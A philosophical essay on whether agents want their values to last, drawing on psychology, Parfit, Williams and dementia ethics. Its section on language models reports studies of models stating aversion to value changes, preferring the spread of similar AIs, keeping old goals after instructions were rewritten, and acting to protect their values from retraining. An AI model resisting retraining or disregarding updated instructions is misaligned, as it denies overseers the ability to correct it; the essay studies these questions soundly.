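The argument from caring therefore best supports the necessity claim for agents that can reflect on their desires and have committed themselves to some of them. Such an agent wants to keep those desires for as long as its commitment lasts, which might be until next month's concert or until it dies. If it has joined a tradition, it may want others to keep its values after its death. The wish to keep a desire doesn't depend on the desire being useful, so it can explain why the villager might mind losing interest in the bells. But an agent can pursue something for its own sake without such a commitment. Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand might want to finish the count and have no attitude toward its wish to count. If it protects that wish, it will do so in order to finish the count.

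## What people and language models do when their values could change

Expecting an attitude to last is different from wanting it to last. Lena, the young cellist, expects to care much less about music by forty and doesn't mind, while a smoker may expect to crave cigarettes for years and wish he wouldn't. Asking people how much they will change therefore tells us only what they expect. To learn what they want, we need to offer them a change, or a way to avoid one, and see what they choose.

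The two are still connected, because an agent has reason to protect its values only if it thinks it might lose them. If Gandhi thought no pill could change his hatred of killing, he would have no such reason to refuse the pill.

### Expecting to stay the same

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 how important ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. The participants came from the website of a French television show about happiness, and 82 per cent were women. They filled in the questionnaire a second time, some as they would have answered it ten years earlier and others as they expected to answer it ten years later.

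The researchers then compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted for the next decade with the changes that 40-year-olds remembered from the last one. Overall, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The standardised regression coefficient for predicting rather than remembering was −0.46, where 0 would mean no difference. The gap was smaller among people aged fifty and over, at −0.34.

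These figures depend on people's memories of what they used to value. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the effect would be easier to believe if the researchers had measured actual change. They did have a partial check for personality, which they studied in a separate French sample of 7,519 people. They compared this sample with 3,808 American adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the Americans' two sets of results agreed at 0.52. The French participants' present answers agreed with their remembered ones at 0.51 and with their predicted ones at 0.65. The French participants therefore seem to have judged how much they had changed fairly accurately, but underestimated how much they would change. However, the two samples took different tests, and there was no similar check for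 values.

Berreby, a journalist, reports another criticism, made by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. In one of the studies, the researchers asked 7,130 people about their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend. Some predicted whether each would be the same in ten years, and the others said whether each had been the same ten years before. Suppose someone gives each of the five a 30 per cent chance of changing. Her best prediction for each is "the same", but if the changes are independent, the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Similarly, someone who expects her values to shift but can't tell in which direction may do best to predict that they will stay the same.

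Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation by simply asking 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change. People still expected to change less than people ten years older reported having changed. Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply to that result, but we can't tell from it whether people were thinking of their values when they answered.

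The expectation can affect how much people are willing to pay for things. In a study of 170 adults, people said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see, within a week, the band that had been their favourite ten years before. The first group presumably assumed they would still love the band. They weren't paying to make sure of that, so we can't infer from their offers whether they wanted their taste to last. If anything, people this confident may do less to protect their values, since they see no danger of losing them.

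Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two likely causes, but their data don't show which is right. People may find it hard to imagine how they will change and conclude that they probably won't. Or they may think their values are admirable and be reluctant to consider losing them. The second explanation comes closer to wanting one's values to last. But on that explanation, people want to think well of themselves, and a false belief that their values will last would satisfy that desire as well as a true one.

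### Refusing to be changed

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, came closer to testing what people want. In four studies, they examined whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

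According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), a blog post about the research, people rated nineteen traits by how fundamental they were. Reflexes came lowest, and empathy and kindness highest. Most of these traits aren't values, but some are closely related to them.

A drug that makes people kinder is almost the opposite of Gandhi's pill. Someone who values kindness and wants there to be more of it has a reason to take the drug. If she refuses, it can't be to stop her kindness from weakening. Mind Hacks reports that the concern people mentioned most was authenticity, which suggests they wanted their kindness to be their own.

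Riis and colleagues also found that the wording of advertisements mattered. When a slogan presented a drug as *enabling* a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people were no longer more reluctant to enhance fundamental traits than less fundamental ones. The slogan didn't alter what the drug would do, so people seem to have objected to something other than change itself, perhaps to changes that appeared to come from outside them, much as the judge who came to value mercy would listen to arguments but refuse a pill. Moral disapproval doesn't fully explain their answers either. How morally acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

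Research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi, which Pettigrew cites, suggests that emigrating tends to change people's values, yet people still choose to emigrate. We can't conclude that they don't mind the change. Some may not expect it, especially if people generally expect their values to stay the same. Others may expect it and regret it, but need the work or the safety more. We would learn more from emigrants who expect their values to change and could easily prevent it, for instance by settling among people from home. If they didn't try to, that would be evidence that they didn't much want their old values to last.

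### Asking language models

A large language model learns to produce text from a huge amount of human writing, and developers usually train it further to act as an assistant. If the model writes that it would rather keep its values, it may be imitating how people talk about theirs, or it may have learned to say so in the later training. It may also state the preference consistently and never act on it. We would have better evidence that it wanted to keep its values if it took steps to keep them and changed those steps when they stopped working.

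Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied stated preferences. They took 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility to each outcome *x*, with an average μₓ and a variance σₓ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

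P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model chooses *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The fit was better for larger models, which means that their choices were more consistent with a single ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how models rank changes to their own values by adding outcomes in which a model's preference between two things reverses in the future. Suppose a model gives the fall in poverty a utility of 2, a horse 0.3 and a kayak 0.1. The severity of a reversal is the difference between the two utilities, so coming to prefer the kayak to the fall in poverty has a severity of 1.9, and coming to prefer the kayak to the horse has a severity of 0.2. The correlation between a reversal's severity and the utility the model gave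 that reversal fell as models got larger, so larger models had a stronger tendency to rank severe reversals below mild ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models are less inclined to accept substantial changes to their values, but add that this doesn't indicate that present models actively resist such changes.

The measure compares severe reversals with mild ones, so it doesn't show how averse a model is to change in general. A model would score about zero if it were indifferent to every reversal or equally averse to all of them. A model could also rank a severe reversal low without being attached to its present values. Most people would be alarmed by a machine that preferred a kayak to a fall in poverty, and a model that had learned to imitate their judgements would rank a future in which it had that preference low.

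The same researchers found that models had some preference for the spread of AIs similar to themselves. For each outcome in which an AI reproduces, the researchers multiplied the new AIs' similarity to the original by how much the outcome helped the original reproduce. Models' utilities correlated moderately with the resulting scores, at above 50 per cent for some models. This is again a stated preference, and similarity between AIs can involve much more than shared values.

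Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, question whether a model has a single set of preferences. They had five models make similar choices either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but rankings within categories often changed. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Choices about self-preservation were among the more sensitive to context.

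Trhlik and colleagues also cite a recent Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a model), which found that models' preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. The test covered one family of models and a narrow range of questions about welfare. People's preferences also vary with context, but this variation makes a model's apparent wish to keep its values harder to interpret. If a model ranks outcomes one way in a news article and another way in a video script, we need to know which ranking it would be trying to keep.

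A model might also have stable preferences that make no difference to its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models made consistent choices. Utilities fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the others. The researchers then set the models four kinds of writing task, including essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was the best. The outcome varied between ones the model had ranked high and ones it had ranked low.

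A panel of three other models, which didn't know about the incentives, compared 8,400 pairs of results. Leaving out ties, the work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have done better. They did worse work when the money would go to a plainly harmful cause, so what the sponsor would fund did affect them. But the researchers had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse work may have been a trained habit.

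Zhou and Ackerman didn't offer models the chance to keep their values as a reward, but their result makes it risky to assume that a model that says it wants to keep its values would act to keep them.

### Keeping a goal through a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) told four models to manage a simulated investment fund, either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. They then put the models under pressure to pursue the other goal, for example through emails from employees complaining about the fund's direction. They ran each version with 20 random seeds and measured *goal drift*, how far a model departs from the goal in its instructions. If a model puts 80 per cent of its budget into shares that suit its goal without pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

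When the instructions merely stated the goal, drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for models told to seek profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to reduce emissions. Drift was much lower when the instructions emphasized that the goal was the model's only one.

In another version, models had to pursue profits for a while as a means to reducing emissions, and then return to the goal of reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to it almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of seeking profits, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. In the runs that also included pressure, the researchers asked each model at the end what its goal was, and GPT-4o mini usually gave a different goal from the one in its instructions. Like Marian on the second day, it didn't treat the original goal as one it was failing to achieve.

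Unlike Marian, the model may never have had a chance to decide whether to keep the goal. Arike and colleagues think that models drift mainly because they copy patterns in the text so far. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier messages with random strings, it drifted more as the strings accumulated. A single message of the same total length had much less effect. Most of the correlations in this test weren't statistically significant, so they call the result only suggestive. Copying could also explain why some models stay on course under constant pressure, since a model can do that by repeating what it did at the start. If so, we can't infer whether a model wants to keep its goal from whether it drifts.

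Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its original goal, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

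The researchers also changed the goal itself. After a model had spent 15 rounds seeking profits, they rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits, though a version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

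Menon and colleagues can't tell whether Qwen and Claude failed to notice the new instructions or chose to disregard them. A model that simply continued as before would behave the same way, so keeping the original goal doesn't show that they were trying to preserve it. The models that switched gave up their goal without resistance. A defender of the necessity claim could say that these models only ever valued following their instructions, which can be tested. When a user's message contradicted the original instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the instructions in every run, which fits the defender's suggestion. The Gemini models mostly didn't, so if they had a deeper value, it was something else.

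All these goals came from a prompt, and a model may treat them differently from what it acquired in training. Arike and colleagues note that models have sometimes acted to protect their existing values from retraining when no prompt told them to. This behavior is closer to the goal preservation that the instrumental argument predicts.

### How training affects a model's response to change

A preference can be hard to change even if the agent has no desire for it to last. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that started with different preferences about political parties but ended up with similar ones. They then tried five ways of reversing these preferences, some through the model's input or internal activity and others by altering the model itself. Versions with the same final preference could still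 differ in how easily it flipped, depending on what they had preferred after the first stage of training. Someone raised in a strict faith may likewise find it hard to give up, even if he wants to.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed how models respond to losing a goal without giving them a new goal. They trained versions of five models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. They taught one version of each model that it *is* its goal, whatever that goal may be, and that it ends when no system pursues that goal. They taught another version the same about its preferences. They filtered the dialogues to remove any statement of what a model wants or should do.

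They then asked each model whether it approved of a proposal to replace its goal or preferences. The models that identified with their goal rejected a new goal 8 percentage points more often than the original models did, and those that identified with their preferences rejected new preferences 24 points more often. The models that identified with their goal also approved of being replaced by an identical system 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original models.

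If these answers reflect what the models want, then how much an agent minds losing a goal depends on more than the goal. Two versions of a model could have the same goal but differ in whether they would accept a replacement. But the answers may also come from imitating human writing, which is full of people who don't want to end. A model that has learned that it ends with its goal may answer as such a person would. Hao and Ho tested only choices in imagined situations, so their results don't show whether the models would act on those choices.

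The original models' answers also depended on the options. In one scenario, a model was building its successor and was the last to hold its preferences. The original models chose to pass their preferences on 98 per cent of the time, but none of the four options put the human operator in charge. In another scenario, they could make the successor a continuation of themselves or have it follow the operator, and they chose the operator 96 per cent of the time. The second scenario didn't ask specifically about preferences, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the models may favour keeping their preferences when nothing else is at stake but readily defer to the operator when they can. That would fit a weak form of the claim that agents *usually* want their values to last, other things equal.

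## Survival of the person and survival of the values

When Hao and Ho taught language models to identify with their goals, the models usually approved of a proposal to replace them with an identical system. A person could also accept such a replacement if all she wanted from survival was for her values to continue.

Suppose Tomas has spent thirty years restoring a salt marsh, and his doctor tells him he will die within a month. He may be upset because the marsh could deteriorate, or because nobody else loves it as he does. If those are his only reasons for wanting to live, a successor who loves the marsh just as much should console him completely. If he would still have reason to be upset, his concern for himself is more than concern for his values.

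### Reasons to go on living

In "The Makropulos Case", the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person's reasons to go on living come from what he called categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or to fight for justice. Many other desires are conditional on being alive. Someone who will be alive tomorrow will want a meal and a roof over her head, but these desires don't give her a reason to be alive.

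Williams's example is Elena Makropulos, a character in an opera who has lived for 300 years at the biological age of 42. Everything that could mean much to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she is bored with life. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would end up in a similar position. To have a reason to live until some future time, a person must still be the same person then, and her life must offer some hope for the categorical desires she has now. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, takes Williams to think that she can't remain the same person unless she keeps some of those desires. An immortal would therefore either keep her desires until they no longer moved her, or replace them and cease to be herself.

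Mitchell-Yellin sees a problem with this. If Elena has lost all her categorical desires, then by Williams's standard she no longer exists, so she can't be bored. If she still has them but feels detached from them, something must explain the difference between a desire she identifies with and one she doesn't. Another desire can't explain it, because we could ask whether she identifies with that one too.

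Mitchell-Yellin suggests that we think about values instead. Like Scheffler, he takes valuing to involve beliefs, emotions and reasons, and he includes a disposition to want to protect or promote the thing. Once a watch is on your wrist, it makes no sense to go on wanting to get it, but you can still value it. So an immortal can have what she values and still have something to live for. He thinks she should worry more that the things she values will disappear from the world.

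This would explain why Tomas's love of the marsh gives him a reason to live, but it doesn't follow that somebody else could live in his place. Mitchell-Yellin keeps Williams's requirement that the future person be the same person, though he allows that we might relax it. He also distinguishes wanting to protect something from wanting it to be safe. If a trustworthy oracle told him that his watch would always be safe, he might no longer need to stay alive for its sake. Similarly, a reliable successor may be enough if Tomas wants only that the marsh should flourish, but not if he wants to look after it himself.

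Some people also seem to fear death without having anything in particular to live for. The blog post *My attitude towards death* describes a fear that was strongest when its writer was in primary school and had little to do with missing any particular part of life. The writer experiences it as quite distinct from loving life. Williams could reply that his theory is about reasons to live, and that a fear may not be a reason. But if the fear is common, people's concern for their values doesn't fully explain why they want to survive.

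### Dividing in two

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that personal identity is not what matters in survival. He imagines that his body is fatally injured, along with the brains of his two identical brothers. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Each of the two people who wake up has his character and seems to remember his life. Parfit thinks this operation will probably never be possible, but he uses it to work out what we care about:

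1. He would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into one brother's body.
2. People have survived with half their brain destroyed, so he would also survive if the surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other.
3. When both halves survive, his relation to each of the resulting people is just what it would have been if the other half had been lost.
4. He can't be the same person as both of them, because they are two different people, and nothing could make him one of them rather than the other.
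5. The best description is therefore that he is neither. Yet his relation to each contains everything that ordinary survival contains, so he should regard the operation as about as good as surviving.

Someone who saw division as death would be like someone who refused a drug that doubled his years of life because he thought taking it would kill him. The only difference is that after a division the extra years run at the same time as the others.

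What matters, according to Parfit, is *relation R*, which is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. Two people, or one person at two times, are connected when there are direct links between them, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an intention that is later carried out, or a lasting trait of character. They are continuous when overlapping chains of such links join them. Parfit writes

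PI = R + U,

where PI is personal identity and U is the fact that relation R holds between a person now and only one person later. Whether a second person wakes up in another room makes no difference to what the first one is like or how he is related to Parfit. U can therefore add little of value, and most of what we value in identity must come from R.

This argument removes the requirement that the survivor be the same person, but it doesn't show that only our values need to survive. Relation R includes memories and intentions as well as values, and Tomas's successor would have none of his memories. R also requires a causal connection between the two minds. Parfit accepts any kind of cause, but if the successor learned to love marshes in another country and has never heard of Tomas, nothing in his mind caused anything in hers. If he had taught her, there would be at least one link between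 them.

Even that link might matter little. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. The fiftieth person in a line of descent may inherit the first person's ability to speak and swim, but none of the features that set the first apart from everyone else. He says there is then no *distinctive* connectedness between them. If millions of people share a value with Tomas, it connects them to him much as being able to swim does.

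Parfit gives a person's values an important place in survival. He imagines that only the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner give his life meaning, and that he is about to fuse into one person with a conservative who hates Wagner. The result would be "a tone-deaf floating voter", and Parfit thinks this might be nearly as bad for him as death. But he might be glad if hypnosis removed his laziness, his fear of flying and all his memories of a wretched life, although this would also make him less connected to his later self. How good it is for him to survive as someone depends on how closely connected they are and on whether he values what that person is like.

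Parfit also thinks that most of us would regret losing our strongest desires. If he now cares deeply about achieving something, he would regret coming to care about something else instead, even if the change were gradual and left his psychological continuity intact. This supports the claim that people *usually* want their values to last, but Parfit wants other things to last as well. He would deeply regret losing his memories, for example, and he wants his life to have some unity.

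### The Russian who expects to lose his ideals

Parfit's best-known example of a person who identifies with his values first appeared in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973). A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist."

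In middle age he does lose them. He asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise. Normally the person who received a promise can waive it, as long as his judgement is sound. If someone has made you promise never to give him cigarettes, you may ignore his pleas because addiction clouds his judgement, but the Russian's judgement isn't clouded. His wife may still feel bound. If so, Parfit suggests, she thinks of the young man she married as an earlier self, whom her husband has replaced and can't speak for. She might divide her husband's life in two, as a historian divides Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

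Parfit doesn't take this way of speaking literally. The loss of the man's ideals is like a death in some ways but not in others, since he has a later self. In the 1973 paper, Parfit says that his view of identity makes such claims about commitments more plausible but doesn't entail them. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit allows, and that living in a world where people saw themselves this way might be much harder than he thinks.

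The Russian's precautions are also not meant to preserve his ideals. He doesn't ask his wife to keep him reading socialist pamphlets, or to keep him away from other landowners. His document ensures that the peasants will get the land even if he dies or stops wanting them to have it, so it protects the realisation of his value but not his commitment to it.

He may also not fully believe that he will cease to exist. Suppose a doctor tells him that the cynical landowner he may become will suffer agonising kidney stones. If the landowner were just another man to him, he would feel pity at most, and might even be pleased. But he would probably be frightened, and might start drinking more water to prevent them.

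### When people say that someone has changed

Ordinary people seem to share some of the Russian's attitude. Mitchell-Yellin reports that Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked people to imagine meeting someone they had known at 25 and hadn't seen for forty years. Participants were most likely to judge the acquaintance a different person if his moral traits had changed, for instance if he could no longer tell right from wrong or had become insensitive to other people's suffering. Changes in personality, memory, cognition, preferences or perception had less effect.

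In 2015 the same researchers compared judgements about people with different neurodegenerative diseases. Frontotemporal dementia mainly affects moral traits, while Alzheimer's disease mainly affects memory. People were more likely to judge that a patient had become essentially different if the patient had frontotemporal dementia than if the patient had Alzheimer's. Prinz and Nichols (2017) found a similar pattern when people judged their own identity and when the person had chosen the moral change.

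These results don't show that a person survives only if her values do. Nichols now takes the judgements to be about qualitative identity (what someone is like), and not necessarily about whether one and the same person still exists. A woman can say that her husband came back from the war a different man without thinking she is now a widow. And if Parfit is right, even a correct judgement about identity wouldn't settle what matters in survival.

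Moral traits are also not the same as values. The ability to tell right from wrong is a capacity rather than a value, and many of the things people value, such as books or salt marshes, have little to do with morality. Mitchell-Yellin suggests that moral traits may be a subset of values. But a love of marshes might count as a preference in these experiments, and changes in preferences had less effect on people's judgements.

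Finally, the experiments show which losses make someone seem like a different person, but they don't show that keeping the same moral traits is enough to make someone seem like the same person. A grandmother and a stranger can both be kind without anyone taking them for the same person.

### When the person stays and the values go

If self-concern is really concern for one's values, a person should care no more about his own future without his values than about a stranger's future. Dementia provides a partial test, since it can take away some values while leaving the person alive and able to enjoy things.

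*Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) describes Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and is reasonably content in a care home. He often walks around half undressed and gets little privacy, and he doesn't seem to mind. His children are disturbed because he used to consider propriety and privacy essential to living with dignity. The paper also describes Ms Bell, who has relatively advanced dementia and happily gives away heirlooms she once very much wanted to keep in the family.

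Franklin-Hall asks whether these people's old values still affect what is good for them. On what he calls the Presentist Model, they don't, because nobody can have an interest in something they can no longer care about. On the Status Model, associated with Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska, a person's old values count only once she has lost the ability to have attitudes of the right kind. In Jaworska's later work, this is the ability to care about anything. Franklin-Hall points out an odd consequence. If Ms Bell still cares about pleasing her neighbours at 85, her wish to keep the heirlooms in the family doesn't count, but if by 88 she no longer cares about anything, it counts again.

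Franklin-Hall's own proposal, the Revision Model, considers each value separately. If someone can still understand why she valued something and has changed her mind, her new view replaces the old one. But if dementia has made her unable to understand the old value, she has not revised it, and it can still help to determine what is good for her, alongside whatever she enjoys or cares about now. On this model, the Russian's ideals would no longer bear on his good in middle age, because he still understands them and has rejected them. His wife could accept this and still think that she must keep her promise, since the model is about people's interests and not their commitments.

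Franklin-Hall leaves theories of personal identity aside, but he notes that a patient who has lost an old value may keep enough memory and personality that it would be hard to deny he is the same person. Mr Amato's children seem to think of their father as the same person. They want him to be properly dressed for *his* sake. If they cared only about propriety, they could serve it just as well by properly dressing any other resident. His old value matters to them because it was his, so their concern for it depends on their concern for him.

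Neither patient has lost every value, so these cases don't show what would be left if someone did. Dworkin's distinction between critical and experiential interests helps answer that question. Our *critical interests* are in things that make our lives genuinely better, such as achievements and relationships, and they depend partly on our convictions. Our *experiential interests* are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Someone who no longer valued anything could still have experiential interests, because they could still be cold, in pain, or comforted by a warm bath.

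### Whose pain is it?

Suppose Tomas learns that he will not die after all. Instead, an injury will leave him with his body and memories but none of his values. He will remember every bird on the marsh and not care whether any survive. A stranger will come to love everything that Tomas loves now. Both men will then need a painful operation. If Tomas's concern for himself followed his values, he would dread the stranger's operation as his own and feel only ordinary sympathy for the man with his memories. Probably few people would react this way.

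Parfit discusses a more extreme case, adapted from another of Williams's arguments. A callous surgeon is going to operate on him while he is conscious and in pain. During the operation, the surgeon will remove all of Parfit's memories, then make him believe he is Napoleon, and finally give him Napoleon's character. None of this seems to give him a reason to expect the pain to stop, or to dread it less. At most, Napoleon's character might help him bear it better.

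Parfit replies by considering a range of cases in which the surgeon makes more and more of these changes. After the first few, the person on the table would still be him, but at the far end, where the two have no memories or traits in common, the person would not be. In the middle, there is no true answer to whether the person would be him, but he would know everything if he knew how closely the two were connected. He admits that this is very hard to believe, since we struggle to imagine that someone in agony could be neither wholly us nor wholly someone else.

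Even if Parfit is right, his reply doesn't help show that self-concern is concern for one's values. On Parfit's view, Tomas still has something to fear, because the man who wakes up with his memories is connected to him in many ways, whereas the stranger is connected to him in hardly any.

A defender could say instead that Tomas's wish to avoid pain is itself one of his values, so the injury won't take away all his values unless it takes that one too. But this wish is about himself. The stranger may express her wish in the same words, but she wishes that *she* should not suffer, and giving her the anaesthetic would not fulfil his wish. A successor can come to love the same marsh as her predecessor, but if she acquires a wish for her own comfort, that wish is about a different person. So even if self-concern is a value, someone who shares it can't replace the person whose value it is.

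A similar problem arises for attempts to base concern for one's own future on desires. *Prudence and Perdurance* defends the view that a person consists of different stages at different times, and asks why one stage should care about another. Its example is Jeremy, who at 13 doesn't care at all what happens to him at 89. The paper argues that rationality about means and ends is still enough to give each stage some reason to promote the wellbeing of later ones. If this is right, Jeremy needs no special reason beyond his desires to look after himself. But he would still have a reason to care about his own later stages, which may share none of his values at 13, rather than about whoever does share those values.

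### Loving a person and loving what they value

Love raises a similar difficulty. Frankfurt holds that a person who loves someone won't accept a substitute. If Tomas's wife loved him only for his devotion to the marsh, she should be equally happy with his successor, and she would have no reason to grieve if the successor arrived on the day Tomas died.

Parfit considers how far a substitute could be acceptable. He imagines falling in love with Mary Smith, who lives in a community where people use a machine once a year to destroy their bodies and create exact copies of themselves with youthful bodies. He thinks he ought to love the copy, who would have Mary's character and seem to remember their life together. But he couldn't simply transfer his love to Mary's identical twin, because mutual love involves a shared history. Tomas's successor is in a worse position than the twin, since she doesn't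 even look like Tomas.

Williams suggested that if we didn't love a particular body, we would have to love a *type* of person. Someone who loved the type might visit a run-down Mary Smith who lived nearby rather than see no Mary Smith at all, just as an opera lover might go to a poor provincial production of *Figaro*. Parfit agrees that this would be a disturbing way to love, and adds that a type can't love anyone back. But he thinks we can avoid this view without saying that we love bodies, because we love an individual with a continuous history.

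The defender's best reply is that love can also end when someone's values change. The Russian's wife loves the young man she married, not the cynic he became. Parfit quotes a scene from a novel by Solzhenitsyn in which a woman who has waited fourteen years for her husband fears that a stranger will come home with his name. These women may be unable to love a man who has lost what he once cared about, but neither would be satisfied with another man who had the right ideals.

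Love also affects what the dying want for themselves. A father who knows he will die soon may hope someone else will love his daughter and bring her up with the values he would have taught her. If he finds such a person, he has good reason to be relieved, but he may still wish he could live to see her grow up.

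## Whether the persistence of values could be central to morality

A dying father may want both his values and his daughter to outlive him. According to the priority claim, what matters morally is that the values survive. Someone could argue for it like this:

1. What agents care about most is their values.
2. Values can outlast the individuals who hold them.
3. Morality should be concerned with what agents care about most.
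4. So morality should be concerned with the persistence of values, and not with the persistence of individuals.

### Gaps in the argument

The first premise could mean that agents care most about the things they value. That is true but trivial, and many of those things are people. The father cares most about his daughter, so by the third premise morality should be concerned with her. The premise could also mean that agents care most about *having* their values, which is false of the astronomer waiting for her comet and probably of most parents.

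The second premise is true, but lasting a long time doesn't make something important. A plastic bag, for example, can outlast the person who used it. Many values also end before their holders do, and Lena's love of the cello may be one of them.

We might accept the third premise because what people care about matters *to them*. When we keep a promise to a friend who has died, we usually do it for the friend's sake. But in that case the friend matters more fundamentally than his values, which matter because they were his.

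Even if the premises showed that the persistence of values matters, individuals could matter too, or matter more. To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs to show that individuals matter only as holders of values.

The writers who come closest to the priority claim each defend only part of it, so anyone who wants to defend the whole argument has to assemble it from parts. Principia Cybernetica holds that the survival of genes counts too. The philosopher Stephen Pepper treats survival as one of two sources of value. Scheffler and the philosopher G. A. Cohen think we have reason to preserve valuable things, but they don't infer that individuals are unimportant.

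### Survival as the primary value

Principia Cybernetica combines two approaches to ethics. The first is to look for goals that would make a stable system if everyone had them. Universal murder fails this test because it would leave nobody to murder. The second is to look to nature. Principia Cybernetica holds that a primary value must be consistent with natural selection, and it chooses survival. It would therefore reject making everyone perfectly happy with opioids if the happiness couldn't last.

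This view doesn't favour keeping any particular value. Its proponents also accept what they call the Red Queen Principle, that anyone who stops innovating will eventually lose to competitors who don't. A code of conduct might survive for a thousand years by changing one rule at a time until none of the original rules remained. The code would have done well by the standard of survival, but its first followers might think everything they cared about was gone.

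In *Survival Value*, Pepper (1969) argues that natural selection is itself a source of values. A nail in your shoe gives you a need, which makes acts correct or mistaken depending on whether they relieve it. Pepper calls anything that sorts acts or objects in this way a selective system, and thinks such systems set up norms. Since natural selection sorts organisms by how well they are adapted, he concludes that it sets up norms too. He extends this to societies, whose cultural patterns compete much as species do.

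But Pepper calls it a caricature to say that mere survival is the supreme end. He thinks human values have two opposite poles, satisfaction and adaptation, and that in an emergency people may have to give up much satisfaction to survive. He was particularly worried about nuclear war.

The comparison with the nail is weak. You have a reason to take the nail out because it hurts you, but natural selection has no feelings or needs, so the extinction of a badly adapted species doesn't relieve it of anything. Pepper considers the reply that survival is only a condition for having values, and answers that this ignores how selection actively produces some kinds of valuing and blocks others. But something can shape our values without being valuable. A drought can determine what a village grows, and so what its people like to eat, even if it is good for no one. The example of nuclear war doesn't help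 his case much either, because nuclear war would also be terrible by the standard of satisfaction.

### Why what lasts need not be good

The best-known objection to this kind of ethics is in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore points out that the survival of the fittest means only "the survival of the fittest to survive". If the earth gradually cooled, a species we think far lower than ourselves might outlive us, and Darwin's theory would explain this just as well.

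Moore's main target is Herbert Spencer, who wrote that conduct gains ethical sanction as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Moore replies that Spencer has tried to show only that such conduct is more evolved, but writes as though he had shown that it is better.

Moore allows that evolution could be relevant to ethics in other ways. What is more evolved might in fact be better, or a reliable sign of what is better. But we could find this out only if we already knew what was better. We might also learn from evolution what we can achieve and how, which Moore considers a useful but modest contribution.

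Principia Cybernetica avoids the simplest form of this objection because it doesn't claim to derive its primary value from nature. But this leaves it with little reason to choose survival as the primary value. A value is consistent with natural selection as long as it doesn't cause the people who hold it to die out. Kindness and stamp collecting probably both meet this condition, and neither has to get its importance from survival.

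The economist Robin Hanson, in *Neo Social Darwinism*, replies that the charge of a naturalistic fallacy counts no more against evolutionary ethics than against any other concrete claim about what is good. We can ask whether what survives is really good, just as we can ask whether the greatest happiness is. This is a fair reply to someone who objects only to defining goodness in terms of survival. But people who think happiness is good can support their view, for instance by pointing to how bad pain is for whoever feels it, and a defender of survival needs similar support. Hanson doesn't try to provide it, because he uses natural selection only as a guide to promoting whatever we already want to promote after our deaths, and Moore's objection doesn't apply to that use.

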